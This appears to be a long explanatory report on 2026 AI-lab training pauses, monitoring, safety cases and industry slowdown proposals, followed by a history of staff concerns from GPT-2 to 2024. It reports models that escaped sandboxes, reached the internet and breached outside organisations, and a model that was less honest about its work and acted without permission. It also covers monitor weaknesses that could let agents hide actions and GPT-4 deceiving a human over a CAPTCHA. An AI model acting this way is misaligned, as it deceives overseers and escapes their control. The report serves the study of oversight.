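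OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining projects one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

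OpenAI was also slowing work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. That slowdown began with internal test results, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), while the wider halt followed an attack on other companies. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also admitted to a gap in its monitoring. It had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all use that involves tools.

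The new system works in stages because harmful actions are rare. Suppose models take 10 million actions, 100 of which are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, too many for staff to investigate in time. If a slower, more thorough check cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, about 100 false alarms would remain. OpenAI's first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every token, and AI investigators that cost more to run examine whatever it flags.

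OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the system first flagged it, which may be too long if the agent has already reached the internet. By September, OpenAI was describing monitors that could stop suspicious activity automatically.

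This monitoring may slow the company more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference takes about 20% more computation than running it unmonitored. With a fixed number of chips, that would leave about 83% of their capacity for the work itself, so 12 weeks of monitoring would reduce the work done by as much as a complete two-week stop.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. *Path to Astra*, published four days later, said the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It also described a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The difference is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but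 a test built around a known incident can't show how a model will behave when tempted in a different way.

### The September pause and the model OpenAI did not release

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and asked a public chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the affected run. It also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a much broader halt than the one in August. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

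The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed that day. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

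OpenAI said it had made the necessary fixes and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding what they were doing. The pause was justified, since the company found serious weaknesses just weeks after its August security work. Those weaknesses also cast doubt on the August restart, when OpenAI had judged its defences good enough for a large run.

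In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less consistently honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

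OpenAI told the newspaper that the September pause did not cover this model. The company hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later versions of GPT-6 from it, so it withheld a product but kept most of what it had built. Altman described the decision as normal business, saying users would not have liked the model. Even so, the decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release. It also shows that a good result for one model guarantees little about the next, since OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date four weeks earlier.

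### The 2026 cases side by side

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, some of them months earlier. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks.

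| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model (disclosed 20 July) | Model worked around restrictions during internal use | Staff access | Not disclosed | New tests, more training and whole-session monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's latest models (July–August) | Hugging Face incident and early results for Astra | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
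| OpenAI's largest run | Same | One planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
| Astra (from 7 August) | Company could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Internal work that did not meet stricter controls | Varied by project | Move to better-protected systems | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests and training (July–August) | Followed breaches of three organisations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Unclear | Anthropic |
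| OpenAI's most capable models (September) | Research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use | 11 days | Attack by test agents, then repairs | The Tribune |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Public release | Permanent for this version | None, but the base model remains in use | Mowshowitz |
| Recent Anthropic model (reported November) | Need for more security | Pretraining | Not given | Unclear | Mills |

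Most halts to training and internal use came after a model had got past the limits set on it. The harm ranged from an unwanted public post to attacks on several companies. But OpenAI slowed work on Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before either model was known to have harmed anyone outside the company.

This pattern probably arose because labs had spent years developing tests to run before a release, but treated research systems as relatively safe places to let a model fail. OpenAI says the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, though outsiders have only the company's retrospective testing as evidence. If this is right, OpenAI had the necessary protection in July but had not applied it to its own tests.

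Public cases may also give too gloomy a picture, because a company that postpones a training run and avoids an accident has little reason to announce it, but would struggle to hide an attack by its model on another business. Anthropic's pretraining delay might have stayed unknown if a journalist had not asked the company for comment.

### Who could check

OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt only after it had ended. It announced the September pause while the pause was still in force, but reported on 23 October that it had ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

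Outsiders also could not have detected the pauses by looking at the capabilities of the company's later models. Anthropic's capability index had been rising by 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview. As a rough guide, stopping all progress for 11 days at that pace would leave the index about 0.4 points lower than it would otherwise have been. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, since the 95% range for Claude Opus 5 was more than nine points wide. Electricity use would not show for certain whether a lab had paused either, because the lab can move its chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining and still use about as much power.

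Outside researchers have been able to check some of the safeguards. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. This review is much better than none, but restarting safely depends on the repairs, and the public still has only OpenAI's statement that they were made.

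OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Those organisations may be able to check parts of its account against their own records, which they could not do with its statements about training.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, between the escape and the restart, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The people who want to continue would then have to justify doing so, whereas without a safety case, staff who see a problem have to persuade their colleagues to stop.

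Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, and engineers there usually write them for a particular system in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise tie them to deployment in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. Training is difficult to cover because the model keeps changing. An argument that holds at the start of a run may not hold at the end, so a lab would have to revise it as the run progresses.

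OpenAI's guidelines support such an argument with three kinds of protection, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes in some detail:

- **Alignment training** should make a model less likely to attempt something harmful. Developers would remove flawed tasks that reward cheating, using both AI agents and human reviewers, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which a run may not continue.
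- **Containment** should keep a model that does attempt something harmful from reaching other systems. Developers would use snapshots from the training run itself to attack the test environment and every service the model could touch.
- **Monitoring** should let staff stop whatever gets through. An alert would reach someone on call and automatically pause the run. Developers would also keep records that nobody, including the model, could alter afterwards.

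Another rule is that the automated graders that reward a model should not have access to its written reasoning. If they penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

The case for layers of protection rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model attempts something harmful during a run, a 1% chance that such an attempt gets past the containment, and a 10% chance that staff then fail to stop it. If these chances were independent, the probability of serious harm would be:

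0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

But the layers are not independent. A model that can hack its way out of its test environment may also be good at evading the monitor, and a model that is willing to deceive its developers may behave well in alignment tests. If an attempt had a 20% chance of getting past containment and an escaped model had a 50% chance of evading staff, the result would be one in 1,000, a hundred times worse. The monitoring flaw that METR and Redwood found shows that one skill can defeat several layers. A convincing safety case would need evidence about how the layers fail together, which is harder to get than evidence about each layer separately.

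OpenAI does not claim to have reached this standard. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to the staff's use of the long-running model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers more of the process. It combines containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

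Under the guidelines, OpenAI would still make the most important decision, which is whether its own safety case is good enough. A safety case is most useful when someone who does not want the project to go ahead can reject it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

### Two plans for shared restraint

Each of these stops was one company's decision about its own models. In September, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed that the industry slow down together. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a hostile article, quotes him as writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

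Amodei wanted labs to admit outside evaluators, then coordinate their pace, and eventually cooperate across countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other labs, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company could carry out the other two steps alone.

In November, in the post where he published OpenAI's perplexity figures, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, measured by perplexity and other tests, and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would first have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and further limits would follow. OpenAI also wants labs to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, and to have people look for flaws in each safety case.

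Pachocki sees the matter as urgent because he thinks pretraining research could see a sudden run of breakthroughs, like the one in mathematics, as early as 2027. He expects this because researchers in that field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. AI would help with safety research too, but he doubts it would help enough for that research to keep up. The Free Press Journal notes that he linked to Amodei's essay in support of shared safeguards.

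Amodei's plan would limit how fast models improve, while Pachocki's would limit how far they improve. Suppose labs are at a log-perplexity of 0.76 and agree on a limit of 0.70. They would reach it in one year if log-perplexity fell by 0.06 a year, and in two if it fell by 0.03. Pachocki's limit alone would allow them to race to 0.70 and then wait, perhaps for a long time. A speed limit of 0.03 a year would give them an extra year, but on its own it would let them pass 0.70 whether or not anyone had learned to monitor the models.

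Pachocki's plan therefore has the better stopping rule, because the wait ends when a safety problem has been solved. But it has a serious gap, because a lab could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the saved computation into reinforcement learning, whose gains perplexity doesn't capture. Several of the 2026 halts involved reinforcement learning or tool use, and a limit on perplexity alone would have done little to prevent the incidents behind them. The plan would depend heavily on the "other measurements", which Pachocki has not specified.

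A later post by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, left similar gaps. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from the website ai-today.org, they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but they did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

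### Objections to slowing down together

The most familiar objection to slowing down is that a careful lab will fall behind its competitors. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI says that its own pauses hurt its competitive position. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but fear being the only one that does.

Still, OpenAI stopped twice in 2026 without an agreement, so competition does not rule out short pauses. There is less evidence that one company's restraint encourages another's. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which then had a clear lead, should hold back its larger models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up or OpenAI released an upgrade. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 six weeks later.

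Antitrust law makes an agreement harder. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products could violate it. A safety motive may not protect them, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected public safety. The leading labs would also benefit if an agreement made it harder for smaller companies to catch up. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to a report on accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were slowing AI progress.

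A technical standard is easier to defend under antitrust law than a private agreement about the pace of development. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Legal speed limits, which Amodei proposed in November, would avoid most of the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. National laws would still leave foreign developers free to continue. OpenAI has called for international standards partly for that reason and partly because some countries lack the technical capacity to assess frontier models.

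To enforce any rule, regulators would need an agreed test and access to models that are still in training. A lab that defined its own perplexity test could choose one on which its models never reached the limit. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI says it has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The change would help detect a dangerous run, but would not limit how capable a model may become.

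Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed the simpler option of keeping the most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to this in the statement to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Business Today similarly reports that researchers have warned that internal testing and use carry risks even when customers get only limited versions.

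The events of 2026 support the objection. The attack on Hugging Face, the September escape and the long-running model's public post all began inside OpenAI's research systems, and none required a customer to misuse a model. A lab can also use its strongest model to build a stronger one, so withholding that model from the public may do little to slow the lab down.

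## Staff alarm from GPT-2 to the 2024 resignations

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 from the public because its staff feared people would misuse it. Over the next five years, employees and outside testers raised the alarm about several other systems, and by 2024 some employees were resigning from OpenAI and going to the press. Some of these people feared what a model could do, while others distrusted the company's leaders, whether or not they had seen a model that alarmed them. News coverage often failed to separate the two concerns, especially when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023.

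### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from the web. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could continue an opening with a page or more of coherent prose. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, it wrote something reasonable about half the time. It sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

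OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. The people who had built the model were among those arguing for caution, so nobody had to bypass management to raise concerns. Seven people wrote the post, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped dismiss Altman four years later.

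*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language. Critics said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press attention.

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the matter again after six months. According to MIT Technology Review, the company changed its position in May and began releasing larger and larger versions.

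| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could use that version, how soon others would build something similar, and what experts advised. In August OpenAI said it might still change its plan to release the full model if its partners' findings or actual misuse gave it reason to. That month two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

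OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far when it released the full model in November. This was weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because most people had used only the smaller versions until then, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The delay did help by giving researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text before the strongest version was public.

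The fears now look early rather than foolish. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its much stronger models, but that the models had not meaningfully increased any campaign's audience. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommend staged release, but describes how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

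### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, was instead afraid on behalf of a model. In autumn 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot model, to check whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. Its replies mentioned its rights and a fear of being switched off, and he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. He thought Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it.

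In April 2022 Lemoine sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent the model and complained about Google to a representative of a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. The Washington Post published his story in June, and Google fired him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded" and saying LaMDA had been through 11 reviews.

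Lemoine's published transcript gave little support to his conclusion. He and a colleague had assembled it from several sessions, and he had asked the model whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, a question that invites a yes. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine told her that the model was giving her the answer she wanted, but the same objection applies to his own transcript. A model trained on human writing about feelings can produce similar writing whether or not it feels anything.

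Google was right to reject this evidence, but it went too far when it told the press there was "lots of evidence" against sentience, since researchers have no agreed test for it. That June, Agüera y Arcas himself had written in The Economist that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent when he used LaMDA. The question has since become more respectable, and in 2024 Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to study whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

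### Google's code red

OpenAI's ChatGPT, released a few months after Google fired Lemoine, alarmed Google's managers far more than he had. On 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" because a chatbot that answered questions directly might threaten the company's search business. Google moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to work on AI products. In January the newspaper described a plan to speed up Google's reviews of whether new products are fair and ethical. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said that he had not issued a code red himself.

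Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It ran on a version of LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard before its launch had called it a pathological liar, and that Gennai had overruled a risk assessment in which members of her team said the chatbot was not ready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who made the decision.

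OpenAI had slowed down in 2019 because it feared what its model could do. After ChatGPT's success, Google moved faster because it feared a competitor. Google had announced LaMDA in May 2021 but held back from a general release, partly because such models state falsehoods. That problem remained, but Google now had more to lose by waiting.

### Early reactions to GPT-4

OpenAI already had a much stronger model, GPT-4, when ChatGPT came out. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers before releasing it the following March. One of them, the chemist Andrew White, told the Financial Times that he had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. GPT-4 then suggested a compound that might work as a chemical weapon and found somewhere to have it made. OpenAI trained the released version to refuse many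 requests of this kind.

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for two months in late 2022, told a member of OpenAI's board that he was worried about the model. He has said the early version would help with almost any request, however harmful, and the safety measures he saw did not work well enough for such a strong model. By his account, the director had seen a demonstration but still had not used the model months after it existed, and OpenAI then dropped him from the testing programme for talking about the model. Only Labenz has described these conversations publicly, and he agrees that the released version was much better controlled.

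More formal tests were less alarming. The evaluation team that later became METR found that early versions of the model were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without help. In one exercise, though, the model persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also had early access to GPT-4. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. They looked for problems it was unlikely to have memorised. When they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid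 and resting the laptop on top. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft Research, told the New York Times that his early scepticism had given way to frustration and maybe even fear.

Critics mostly objected to the method. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the same newspaper that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, so nobody could tell how new the test problems were to the model. Other researchers could not repeat the tests because the public version of GPT-4 was different. The paper itself called its approach subjective and informal.

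"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also documented weaknesses in GPT-4. On problems such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with single-digit numbers, GPT-4 was right only 58% of the time if it answered at once. When it wrote out the steps, it made no mistakes even with numbers up to 40. This result has held up better than the paper's argument about AGI, which depends on how one defines the term, because OpenAI's later reasoning models built on the same skill of working in steps.

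Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind frontier AI systems, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about their dangers. He had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains and could surpass people much sooner than he had expected. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, which makes him one of the clearest cases of an employee who left because of what AI might become rather than how his employer was managing it.

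### The Q* reports

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. The board did not give details of his lack of candor. The day before his dismissal, Altman had told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room for one of the most important advances in OpenAI's history, so it was natural to suspect a connection between the advance and the dismissal.

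Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board, before the CEO's dismissal, about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. The report linked this to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a model that could solve certain mathematical problems at grade-school level. The sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances.

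Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what the model could do. The researchers said to have written it did not respond to Reuters' questions. One source said that OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson said the message only told employees about certain media stories and did not comment on their accuracy.

Other outlets soon contradicted the central claim. The Verge quoted a person who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that this denial came from a single source, but Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* also reported that the board had received no letter about Q*. According to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people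 familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same and said it was unclear whether anyone had written one.

Several outlets may have spoken to the same people, so counting sources does not settle this. People close to the board were well placed to know what it had received, but less likely to know about a letter that researchers had drafted and never sent. Sutskever was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, so someone could also have raised a concern with him informally. Nobody has published the letter or publicly admitted to writing it. The claims that researchers formally warned the board about Q* and that such a warning contributed to Altman's dismissal therefore remain unproven.

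Two people familiar with Q* confirmed to The Atlantic that OpenAI had applied the algorithm to mathematical problems, but they doubted that it justified existential dread. Press reports in 2024 linked Q* to the reasoning work that OpenAI released as o1 that September. Q* was still very far from a threat to humanity, but if that link is right, researchers had good reason to be excited about grade-school mathematics, an early sign of the abilities that later models used to solve open problems.

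### Why the board dismissed Altman

The directors' later accounts, several of them under oath, describe a loss of trust. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, former director Helen Toner testified that there had been no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her describing a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Tasha McCauley, another former director, said the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

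Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Mira Murati, who testified that Altman told people opposite things. Her evidence is not fully independent of Sutskever's, because he said in an October 2025 deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo had come from her, and that he had not checked several of her claims with the other people involved.

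He also said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. A discovery in autumn 2023 was therefore probably not the main cause, although it could have affected the timing.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. The review is the strongest evidence against the Q* explanation. Its main weakness is that OpenAI published only a summary, and did so while announcing its full confidence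 in Altman.

Safety was still part of the dispute. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one. Sutskever's memo raised the same matter, but he said in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had happened. Fortune (2025) attributes the dismissal to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. This is compatible with the findings of the review of the dismissal if the directors worried that they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety, but did not think any particular model was dangerous.

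### The Superalignment departures

Most of the public statements from 2024 are also about management. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 both men left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. It closed its AGI Readiness team later that year.

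Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, but did not claim to have seen a dangerous model. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. This could give him a reason to criticise OpenAI, but it is also what one would expect if he meant what he wrote.

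The complaint about computing power had some support from the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given the team its promised share. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company added computing power, because the promise covered only a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. If the total tripled each year, that fifth would be about 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

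Sutskever has not said that he left over safety, though people often count him among those who did. When he resigned, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. In his deposition, he explained that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company.

Other departures involved more specific complaints. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, had written a memo about weak security and shared it with directors. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the company told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him, but OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

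Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned the same month because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Few complaints from this period were confirmed so clearly, and even this one was about a skipped safety check rather than an alarming capability in the model.

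### The exit agreements

The public could not tell how many former employees shared these views, because OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

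Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman said the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. He apologised and said it should never have been in any of the company's documents. Days later, Vox published leaked company papers. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing such terms. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause.

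OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism, and said it would remove the ban from its standard paperwork. Its statement that it had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, but a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. The scarcity of public criticism before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that staff were content. In August, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI treated whistleblowers.

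### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Hinton and two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about their systems' risks than they have to tell anyone, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet subject to regulation. They asked companies to accept four principles:

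- **No bans on criticism:** A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding money that people have earned.
- **An anonymous channel:** Current and former employees could anonymously raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- **Open criticism:** Employees could also speak publicly about risks, as long as they protected trade secrets.
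- **Protection as a last resort:** A company would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth request is the hardest to accept, because it lets employees judge for themselves when the other processes have failed. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it could damage the trust between a company and its staff. Leaders who expect safety researchers to publish what they learn may tell them less. The letter limits this risk by accepting that employees should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one exists.

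OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, which its board had announced after the WilmerHale review. The Decoder adds that the company had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. Neither measure gave employees the anonymous route to regulators and an independent organisation requested in the letter.

The letter mentions human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI, which drew attention to the most dramatic fear. But its argument is about who would find out if a company built a dangerous model, so it does not depend on how capable the models of 2024 were. The letter does not describe such a model or claim that its signatories had seen one.

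California later adopted part of the idea. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not extend the same protection to employees who take confidential information to the press.

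## Staff alarm in 2025 and 2026

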